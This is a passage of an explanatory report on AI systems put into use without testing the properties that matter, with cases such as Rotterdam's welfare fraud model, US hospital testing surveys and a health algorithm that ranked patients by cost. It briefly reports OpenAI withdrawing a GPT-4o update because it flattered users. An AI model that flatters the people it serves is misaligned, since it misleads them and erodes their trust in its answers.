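# AI systems put into use without testing the properties that matter, and the ones later withdrawn

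## What counts as deployment, measurement and withdrawal

Governments, hospitals, police forces and companies use AI systems to help decide who keeps a welfare benefit, which patients get extra care and whom to investigate. Often an organisation starts relying on such a system before anyone has measured whether it works, for whom it fails, or what happens once staff act on its outputs. Some organisations have since stopped using their systems, in a few cases soon after someone measured these things.

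The Dutch city of Rotterdam used one of these systems from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they were receiving money they weren't entitled to. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. In the code, its reporters found a script for checking whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. Women, for example, are over-represented if more than 10 percent of them are in the top 10 percent of scores. Rotterdam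 confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Deployment

An organisation deploys an AI system when it begins to act on the system's outputs in real cases, as Rotterdam did when it first used the scores to choose people to investigate. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "putting into service" slightly differently, as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to its operator for first use or for the supplier's own use. Temporary testing in real-world conditions does not count if the tester meets the Act's requirements.

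That exception may suit a regulator, but people can lose money in a trial just as they can in full use. It is more useful to count a system as deployed once its output can affect the people it assesses. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam, which built its own welfare model, first had the model score recent applications and asked experts to recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Then, from June to August 2023, the city ran the model on all incoming applications, and a flag could bring an investigator to an applicant's home. This report counts the recheck as a test and the three-month run as a short deployment.

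A setting is consequential when a wrong output can cost somebody rights, income, health or safety. Scoring people for welfare fraud is a clear example, but US rules differ on whether it counts. Memorandum M-25-21, issued to federal agencies by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit and government services. The memorandum presumes that detecting fraudulent use of government services qualifies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), due to apply from January 2027, covers decisions about public benefits, health care, jobs, lending and several other domains, but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a model like Rotterdam's might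 well escape it. The bill is broader than the memorandum in another respect, because an output need only be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the result, rather than be a principal basis for it.

In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its public entry on the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Rotterdam stresses that the score only determined who was invited to an interview, and that an employee always judged the case itself. This is a fair point about who made the final decision, but the recipient's problems begin with the investigation. Lighthouse found that small errors had led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands and, for some people, the loss of their benefits altogether. The federal memorandum applies whether or not a human oversees the decision, which seems the better rule.

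### Measurement

A property of a system's behaviour matters if the system's benefit or harm in use depends on it. For a welfare fraud model, one such property is the share of flagged people whose payments were wrong. Another is how the burden of mistaken investigations falls across groups.

Properties like these are often hard to record. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows the social science term "construct" for things that people can't observe directly and have to infer, such as a patient's need for care or a defendant's risk of reoffending. A proxy is an easily recorded quantity that stands in for a construct, as a patient's medical bills might stand in for how ill the patient is.

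Even monthly income can need a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach describe a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system used the total wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month window as its proxy. Someone earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The developers might have caught the problem if they had shifted the start of the window and checked whether the calculated income stayed the same.

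Testing a system's outputs requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers to check them against. Rotterdam's ground truth came from earlier investigations, each of which had ended with a label of fraud or no fraud. These labels existed only for people the city had already chosen to investigate, and "fraud" included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Sometimes there is hardly any ground truth. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey in which one practitioner, who had worked on a project involving illegal fishing, suggested using news reports of offending vessels, or an existing list of illegal fishing, as a stand-in. Ships that nobody caught would appear in neither, so the answers used to test a system can be proxies, just as the data used to build it can.

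Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), gives an example from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Suppose a tester measures a model's mathematical ability with questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered some evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree, which people can support with argument but never establish completely.

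Testing can go wrong in three ways, and an organisation can also test properly and then disregard the answer.

The clearest failure is not measuring the property at all. Rotterdam's unused script is one example, although the city says that other internal assessments eventually found bias. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse that it had never audited its welfare fraud model for bias. The model may not have been biased, but the agency had no way of knowing.

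In other cases, somebody measured a different property instead. In the United States, health-care organisations use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for those with the greatest need, but many of the models predict who will cost the most. If one of two equally sick patients has trouble getting to see a doctor, that patient will have smaller bills and the model will rank them lower, even if it predicts costs very accurately. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, has a similar weakness. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest and counts arrests of innocent people. More testing of the same kind will not expose the problem. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores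 that rely on arrests, and that this agreement would be falsely reassuring.

It is also possible to measure the right property on the wrong people or in the wrong conditions. Amsterdam trained its model on files from past investigations, and in more than half of those the label was "investigation worthy". Among welfare recipients at large, the city's caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent. To see why this matters, imagine a model that catches 80 percent of the problem cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of the good ones. Give it 100 files of which 50 have problems, and it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, so four flags in five are right. Give it 100 files of which 7 have problems, and it flags about 6 correctly and 19 wrongly, so roughly three flags in four are mistaken. Nothing about the model has changed. What changed is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked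 for is really present. (The 7 percent is what caseworkers flagged, so the true rate in Amsterdam could be higher or lower.)

In other cases, the people in charge knew a system's results were poor and used it anyway. Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that its model was only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than picking people at random. The city redeveloped the model every year, so it had regular opportunities to reconsider. Chappidi and Singh's survey found five more projects that went ahead although the practitioner reporting them thought they should have stopped. One respondent had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce false information, but the client still wanted an AI solution. This evidence is weaker than Rotterdam's because it relies on practitioners' concerns rather than failed tests, and the practitioners may have been wrong.

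Each of these failures concerns a particular property, so one system can have several. Rotterdam used its model despite knowing how inaccurate it was, and did not run the script for checking bias. These two failures needed different remedies. Running the script would have shown whether some groups appeared too often among the highest scores. The city already had the accuracy figure, and needed somebody willing to act on it.

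### Withdrawal

Withdrawal is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system. Researchers mostly write "abandonment" for the same thing.

In mid-2021, Rotterdam paused its model while it worked on an update. The city told Lighthouse that internal assessments had uncovered bias it could not eliminate. A story on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund credits outside auditors, who had found that some of the data risked biased outputs and that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Both accounts may be true. According to the register entry, the city looked into an improved model but gave up after concluding that it could not rule out bias through information such as language skills, so the pause became a withdrawal. During a pause, the people affected cannot tell whether it will become permanent, and the organisation may not know either. Malta,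 for example, stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and then, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it.

Repair means changing a system and keeping it. Epic, a US health-software company, sold hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent investigations revealed flaws, Epic overhauled the model, changing its inputs and target, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own data. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a repair, one of four outcomes it reports for systems that critics campaign against. In the other three, the owner changes nothing, drops the system by choice, or has to drop it because of a law or court ruling.

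Withdrawal is different from product recall, and the EU AI Act's definitions of the two terms can mislead. The Act defines a "recall" as any measure to get a system back from the organisations that have it, take it out of service or disable it. It defines "withdrawal" as any measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. In everyday usage, a police department that stops using a product has withdrawn it. This is not a product recall, and the vendor can still sell the product to other departments.

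Researchers disagree about what "abandonment" should cover. Johnson and colleagues define it as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using an algorithm "due to its (potential) harms", and add that the pressure to do so usually comes from the people affected or their allies. They also include decisions never to build a proposed system. Chappidi and Singh classify those decisions separately, as non-development, but count any decision to stop building or using a system as abandonment, whatever the reason. They treat abandonment as "not inherently negative or positive". It may protect the public from a system that does not work, or end a useful one that ran out of money.

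Defining withdrawal by harm requires knowing why an organisation withdrew a system, and organisations seldom explain. Johnson and colleagues found relatively few public statements of reasons, and they suspect that shareholders and financial projections played a part nobody mentioned. Stanford University's language model Alpaca was criticised for spreading misinformation, but when Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining it. Whether Alpaca fits the narrower definition depends on whether one believes the spokesperson. The narrower definition also assumes that harm drove the decision, which is one of the things a study of testing should find out. The wider definition works better here, with the reason for each withdrawal recorded separately where known.

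Johnson and colleagues are right that some critics object to a system's existence and would be no happier with a more accurate version, a point the wider definition can obscure. Better surveillance technology, for example, could still violate civil rights. A good accuracy result would do little to answer that objection, so it would not be odd to withdraw a system after one.

The two papers also count differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Johnson and colleagues treat a product as abandoned if at least one user has dropped it. PredPol, a crime-forecasting product that dozens of US police departments used, therefore qualifies even though some departments kept it. Chappidi and Singh leave out Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating in Pittsburgh.

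Under either definition, a withdrawal doesn't prove that somebody skipped the tests. Amsterdam checked its model for bias, changed it, checked it again and ran a live pilot, then shelved the project in November 2023 because of the pilot's results. Continued use doesn't prove that a system was tested, either. Jordan was still using Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash assistance to poor families, when Johnson and colleagues published their study. Officials there refuse to disclose which indicators of poverty it uses, so outsiders have little means of checking whether the money goes to the families who need it most.

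## How often testing is skipped, and why

There is no general count of AI systems that went into use untested. The best figures come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association, their trade body, surveys them every year about their computer systems, and in 2023 it asked those with predictive models whether they had tested the models. In this survey, a predictive model is software that estimates something about a patient, such as the risk of a fall, sepsis or a missed appointment.

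### What the hospital surveys count

Two analyses of the 2023 survey answers seem to contradict each other. One is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues. It found that 61 percent of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias, according to the university's summary by McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*. The other, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), by the federal office for health information technology, ONC, reported 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias.

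The difference comes from the answer options. Hospitals did not answer yes or no. They reported what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system, choosing from "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" and "don't know". ONC's 80 percent includes everyone from "all" down to "few", so a hospital that owns ten models and has tested one of them counts. If only "all" and "most" count, ONC's figures drop to 63 percent and 44 percent, which is nearly what Nong's team reported. (The leftover two points on accuracy may come from how the two teams treated blank answers.)

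Using the 2024 survey, ONC found that 71 percent of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) put the figure at 66 percent in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, using the same survey. They included hospitals whose models were not built into the electronic health record, the software where staff keep patients' notes and results, which raised the number of hospitals from 1,587 to 1,752. The added hospitals probably tested less.

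| Survey | Analysis | Share of models tested | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ONC | at least a few | 80% | 73% |
| 2023 | ONC | all or most | 63% | 44% |
| 2024 | ONC | at least a few | 82% | 74% |
| 2024 | ONC | all or most | 71% | 57% |
| 2024 | Everson and colleagues | all or most | 66% | 53% |

So by 2024, hospitals that already tested were testing more of their models, but the number that tested any had barely changed. The higher figures show how many hospitals are able to run a test at all. The lower figures are a better guide to whether the model that scored a particular patient was tested, but even they overstate the likelihood, since a hospital that tested most of its models may have left out that one.

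I would be wary, though, of treating the remainder as hospitals that decided not to test.

In 2024, 15 percent of hospitals answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy, 21 percent about testing for bias and 18 percent about monitoring after launch. Another 82 percent had tested at least one model for accuracy, so only about 3 percent could have answered "none". The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested the models, a nurse who acts on a model's score is unlikely to know either.

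Everson and colleagues also counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital carried out on most or all of its models. Just under half did all three, and 33 percent did none that widely. They describe this last group as following none of the practices, which overstates the result because their definition would include a hospital that tested a few of its models.

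Even a hospital that ticked "all" may not have tested what matters. The survey's examples of accuracy are sensitivity, the share of real cases a model catches, and specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly doesn't flag. Neither shows whether patients did better. The survey also doesn't record whether hospitals tested a model before using it, or what they found, so a hospital that found its model useless and kept it would tick the same box as one whose model did well. About half of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and ownership, but this can't correct for hospitals that responded because they had good testing to report.

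The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* repeats the testing questions and adds a separate set for generative AI, the kind that writes text. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used the survey's responses to show that 77 percent of hospitals had generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. They reported who uses these tools and for what, but not who tested them. The 2024 figures therefore seem to be the latest on testing, and they cover only predictive models.

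This gap matters because the most common use of AI in hospitals is now software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Seventy-three percent of hospitals have it. For generative tools, the 2025 questionnaire gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy. A doctor could find a draft useful because it saves an hour of typing, and still miss a wrong dose in it.

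### What AI agent developers publish

For AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the available count covers only what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products. Its researchers looked for public information on eight safety items for each agent, 240 in total, and found none for 135 of them. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four products. Testing the underlying language model is not a substitute, because a model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may do damage once it can send emails or delete files.

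The most autonomous products did somewhat better. Thirteen of the 30 had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, only four of those 13 had published agent safety evaluations: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results.

This doesn't prove that the other developers skipped the tests, since a company can test thoroughly and keep the results private. The AI Agent Index website is inconsistent on this point. One page lists 23 of the 30 agents as having "no third-party testing", while another lists them as having no third-party testing *information*, and an outsider can establish only the latter. The index also records that nine of the agents had published benchmark scores for capability, often without matching safety results,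 so their developers were evidently willing to publish some test results. Customers may be able to learn how one of these agents fails only by using it.

### Why organisations skip the tests

The hospital surveys covered what hospitals had tested, but not why they hadn't tested the rest. Nong's team suggested some likely reasons, listed in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*: cost, underestimating the harm, too little technical skill, no financial reward, and a belief that testing isn't required. That belief is often correct. The other reasons are informed guesses, but evidence supports several of them, as well as some reasons not on the list.

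People often assume that a product works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption. It sorts the ways in which AI systems fail to function and, as Chappidi and Singh describe it, argues for thinking harder about what such systems can and can't do. People can argue for a long time about whether a welfare model is fair, for example, before anybody asks whether it finds fraud. A chatbot is especially easy to take on trust because it writes fluently, even when, like New York City's, it gives business owners wrong legal advice.

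Hospitals may also skip testing because they assume a tool is too minor to hurt anybody. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, suspected "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk than clinical tools". Nong told Tradeoffs, a health-policy podcast, how these tools can do harm. If a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the clinic may book somebody else into the same slot. If the patient turns up anyway, they get five minutes with the doctor and may avoid care after that. Another model might cause unpaid bills to go to a debt collector sooner. Billing and scheduling were also the fastest-growing uses. According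 to ONC, the share of model-using hospitals that applied them to billing rose from 36 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2024, and for scheduling from 51 to 67 percent.

Sometimes an organisation wants to test but has no outcomes to test against. A score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years can't be checked on new defendants for two years. Other outcomes are never recorded. Four respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey of practitioners reported trouble obtaining ground truth. Two of their projects, including one meant to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency users, still reached the stage of building or evaluating a model before they were stopped.

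Using a model can also make its accuracy harder to measure. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to fall, and 30 of them would fall without extra attention. Nurses watch all 100 closely and prevent 20 of the falls. The records then show only 10 falls among the flagged patients, so the model looks much less accurate than it was. To get the true figure, the hospital has to measure accuracy before staff see the scores, or find comparable patients whom nobody watched more closely. Both take planning, and the first option, which is simpler, is no longer available once the model is in daily use.

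Buyers also rely on vendors. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive models used some from their electronic records vendor. Nong's team found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, and suggested that building and testing require much the same skills. Outsiders can struggle to get the data they need for a test. Nong pointed out on Tradeoffs that the public learned of racial bias in one widely used patient-selection model only because researchers obtained the data. Nearly all the AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a firm that buys an agent may be asking its supplier about a model the supplier didn't build.

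Hospitals can buy a model and still test it, so dependence on a vendor explains less of the skipped testing than it first appears to. According to ONC's 2024 data, 80 percent of hospitals using Epic, the leading records vendor, tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of hospitals using other vendors. For-profit hospitals had the highest testing rate of any ownership type, at 83 percent, and 79 percent of them used models from third-party developers. Epic's customers may be richer, or Epic may make testing easier, but the figures don't show which.

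Money and staff explain more. Independent hospitals test much less than those that belong to a group, and for accuracy in 2024 this is the widest gap in ONC's breakdown:

| Tested or monitored all or most models | Independent hospitals | Members of a hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 44% | 66% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Bias, 2024 | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 38% | 62% |

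The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in groups and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Size made less difference. Of hospitals with 400 or more beds, 74 percent tested for accuracy, compared with 75 percent of those with 100 to 399 beds and 65 percent of small hospitals. This suggests that it helps to share a data team, or a test that the group has already run. Nong's team also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins. These are correlations, and hospital groups differ from independent hospitals in many other ways, but lack of skilled staff is the obvious explanation.

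Italy's education system used an algorithm to handle teachers' transfers between schools, as part of a reform called La Buona Scuola. According to Chappidi and Singh, a lack of technical expertise in building the system made it impossible to evaluate, and it was abandoned as a result. An Italian audit report called it "bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented". Money can't be the only reason testing is skipped, however, since Rotterdam already had a script for checking its welfare model for bias, and running it would have cost almost nothing.

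Pressure to go ahead comes from clients, managers and competitors. Chappidi and Singh's respondents described 17 projects that had been abandoned or, in their view, should have been, and five of the 17 went ahead. These were the lease-reading tool whose client wanted AI regardless, and tools to summarise political press material, predict software bugs, help manage security vulnerabilities and detect outbreaks of disease. Three of the five respondents cited problems in development, a category that includes bad data and poor performance, three cited a shortage of resources, and none cited an ethical concern. The five cases show that an expert's doubts can be known inside an organisation without changing the decision. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the survey asked specifically for such cases and only 28 people took part. The same people described 23 other projects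 that they considered justified.

Public bodies also face this pressure from outside. Chappidi and Singh cite interviews by Kawakami and colleagues with US public agencies, which found that external organisations strongly influenced decisions about AI, and that frontline workers' concerns often differed from those of people with more power. Among hospitals, Everson and colleagues think generative AI spread so quickly partly because of imitation, and partly because hospitals hoped it would reduce burnout and bring in more patients. They did not measure imitation, but one of their results is consistent with it. Hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals that did only one to be among the first users of generative AI, rather than planning to start within a year.

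Finally, organisations may have no step at which someone is expected to reject a system. Most of Chappidi and Singh's respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build one. Guides to responsible AI don't help much with that decision, because Kawakami and colleagues found in another study that most are written as if the organisation has already decided to go ahead. In hospitals, Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres found arrangements ranging from a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool to a single person who decided alone. A 2025 survey of health-system finance chiefs, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, found that 70 percent had some kind of process for governing AI, but only 18 percent considered theirs mature.

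Making someone responsible for testing doesn't ensure that it happens. In ONC's 2024 figures, only 3 percent of hospitals had nobody accountable for evaluating their models, and 74 percent had more than one person or group. Yet 15 percent couldn't say whether they had tested for accuracy. ONC compares shared responsibility to how banks check their financial models, where the business unit, the risk managers and the auditors each take a turn. That can work if each has a distinct job. But if a committee, a department head and the IT staff are all accountable for the same test, each can reasonably assume another has done it.

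### The case for releasing early

Releasing a system before testing is finished is not always careless, because some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 10,000. A test on 1,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a million cases in real use would produce about 100 such mistakes. Users also do things that testers did not think of, and some problems become obvious only once many people use a system. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after users complained that it flattered them. It is also hard to learn how staff will react to a system's advice without letting them use it.

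Delaying a useful tool to test it can also harm patients. If a sepsis warning would save one patient a month at a given hospital, a six-month delay for testing would mean six deaths it could have prevented. Strict testing requirements would also be hardest on poorly funded hospitals. Nong described these hospitals as choosing between two bad options: using tools they can't validate, or avoiding AI and perhaps missing out on its benefits. Requiring tests before use would push them towards avoiding AI, and their patients often already have the worst access to care.

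The strongest point in favour of early release, to my mind, is about what the system replaces.

Nurses predicting who will fall and caseworkers judging who is cheating also make errors, and quite possibly nobody has measured how often. Rotterdam's model had poor accuracy, but without the same figure for caseworkers choosing by hand, this doesn't show that the city would have done better without the model. Software can at least be inspected afterwards. Reporters could examine how Rotterdam's model scored people, which they could not have done with a caseworker's instincts.

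These arguments are good, but they justify early release only if the organisation can undo it, measures the results from the first day, and compares them with those of the old way of working.

Switching the software off doesn't reverse the harm it has already done. A doctor can correct a drafted note before it affects anyone, but a family that loses its benefits because of a mistaken flag may fall behind on rent, and even lose its home, before the city reverses the decision. The case for learning from real use is much weaker when mistakes cause this kind of harm, unless the organisation has somebody check the software's decisions before they take effect.

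The argument about rare faults holds only if somebody is looking for them. In 2024 only 58 percent of hospitals with predictive models monitored all or most of them after launch. In the others, a fault that appears once in 10,000 cases could continue indefinitely. The argument also doesn't require releasing a system to everyone at once. A one-in-10,000 fault has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 cases, so a few sites that keep careful records could find it before a million people are exposed.

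The harm done by delay depends on whether the system works, which is unknown until it is tested. If the sepsis warning sends nurses to the wrong beds, the six-month test saves lives. Testing may not reduce adoption much in the end, either. In Everson and colleagues' 2024 data, 80 percent of hospitals that did all three checks were using generative AI or planning to within a year, compared with 79 percent of those that did only one. More of the hospitals that did all three were still at the planning stage, so caution, if that was the reason, seems to have delayed adoption by about a year rather than prevented it. For hospitals that can't afford to test at all, Nong suggests outside help, similar to the regional centres that once helped under-resourced providers install electronic records. That seems better than letting them use whatever they can buy.

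Comparing a system with the old process requires measuring the old process, preferably before replacing it. Rotterdam could have had caseworkers select some of the people to investigate each year and used the model to select the rest, without telling investigators which method had selected each person. The city would then have known how many wrongly paid benefits each method found and how many people were investigated needlessly under each.

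## Naming the property and finding a measure for it

Organisations have to decide what to test a system for before they can test it, but they often default to whatever they already record. It is safer to write down five things, in order, before building or buying a system. The examples come from the previously mentioned American programmes for people with complex illnesses.

1. The decision that the system will change. A hospital has a limited number of places and must choose which patients get them.
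2. Who gains or loses by it. Patients with a place get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients without one may end up in the emergency department.
3. The property on which this depends. The system should pick out the patients whom the programme would help most.
4. The data that would show it. Nobody records how much a programme would help a patient, but hospitals do record diagnoses, test results, emergency visits and bills.
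5. How far those data can depart from the property, and for whom. Bills understate illness in patients who struggle to reach a clinic, and so do diagnoses.

In practice, teams often start with the data they have. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose a target variable, the thing a model is trained to predict. The data scientists wanted a target to be valid, but also simple, predictable, cheap and easy to reuse elsewhere. If a target failed on one of these, for instance because a model couldn't predict it well, they might swap it for another. This is fine as long as somebody checks the new target against the original purpose. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) suggests questions for teams to discuss and document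 when deciding whether to build a system at all. Written answers also let people see, years later, why the team thought that bills were a good guide to illness.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) checked how closely patients' medical bills reflect how ill they are. By then, hospitals across the United States were already using the algorithm under study. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

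They obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the next. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme everyone who scored in the top 3 percent. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

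The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally in predicting costs. Black patients in the top 5 percent of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and white patients $34,059. The industry also judged such products by how accurately they predicted costs, as the Society of Actuaries did when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the same scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

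This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't account for the difference. The researchers suggest transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors as possible reasons. Lower spending meant a lower score, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the cut-off. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the gap in costs was real.

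The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, to find out how much that choice mattered. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
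|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients almost doubles between the top row and the bottom one. A team that looked only at the three middle columns might miss this and conclude that the choice of target hardly matters, since every model predicts each outcome reasonably well. Choosing illness over cost as the target captures about four percentage points less of the costs and about four points more of the illnesses.

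The study also estimates that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers calculated this by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict, so no model could have made them in advance. The table is therefore a better guide to what a new target could achieve, though the estimate does show how large the gap was.

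The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model's target from future cost to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They repaired the model instead of withdrawing it, keeping its inputs and training method, and planned to include the improvement in a later version.

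Even the new target is a proxy. A chronic illness counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest need will benefit most from a programme, which is not always true. Testing that assumption would take a trial of the programme.

### Seven checks on a measure

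Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven forms, each of which can be stated as a question about the measure. The table applies these questions to the health algorithm.

| Form of validity | Question | Medical costs as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes. Sick people tend to cost more. |
| Content | Does it cover everything relevant? | No. It omits care that patients needed and didn't get. |
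| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Mostly. Costs rise with the number of illnesses. |
| Discriminant | Does it also capture something else? | Yes. It captures access to care. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Fairly well. High scorers account for many avoidable hospital costs. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know? | Poorly. Black patients had 58 percent more chronic illnesses but nearly the same average score. |
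| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker patients lose places to healthier ones. |

Costs do well on the checks a busy team is most likely to make. They look sensible, agree with other measures and predict other outcomes. To find the problem, somebody had to ask what else costs might reflect and then compare patients by race, which the algorithm didn't use.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) turns the discriminant question into a statistical test. The team lists one or more outcomes that would each be a reasonable stand-in for its goal, Y₁ to Yₘ, and one outcome the model should not be predicting, Ỹ, which might be race or simply a different outcome from the intended one. The test checks whether the model predicts the intended outcome better than Ỹ. A common practice is to calculate the model's average error on one acceptable outcome,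 Yⱼ. This error is E[ℓ(Yⱼ, f(X))], where f(X) is the model's prediction and ℓ is a penalty for being wrong. A model can score well on this measure while predicting Ỹ even better.

For the health algorithm, a team might list chronic illnesses and emergency visits as acceptable measures, and total spending as one to avoid. Someone must first decide that spending is not the goal. This is harder than the statistics, because a hospital that joined the programme partly to save money may disagree.

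The seven questions apply to language models too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of one language model to grade another's answers. It distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Repeating the test reveals random errors, because the same answer gets different marks. Systematic errors are harder to notice. A grading model that gives higher marks to long, confident answers could mark a legal chatbot consistently, and agree with a second grading model that has the same bias, while both pass advice that is wrong in law. Asking users whether they liked an answer has much the same weakness. Having a lawyer mark a sample of the answers would be slower, but it would measure whether the advice was right.

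### England's 2020 exam grades

In the health case, finding the problem only required looking at data that already existed, but for students in England in 2020, the crucial data did not exist and never would.

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which universities use to select students, and GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16. Each student was to receive the grade they would most likely have got in the exam. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate every student's grade in every subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. According to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), the teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Most of the teachers Ofqual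 interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

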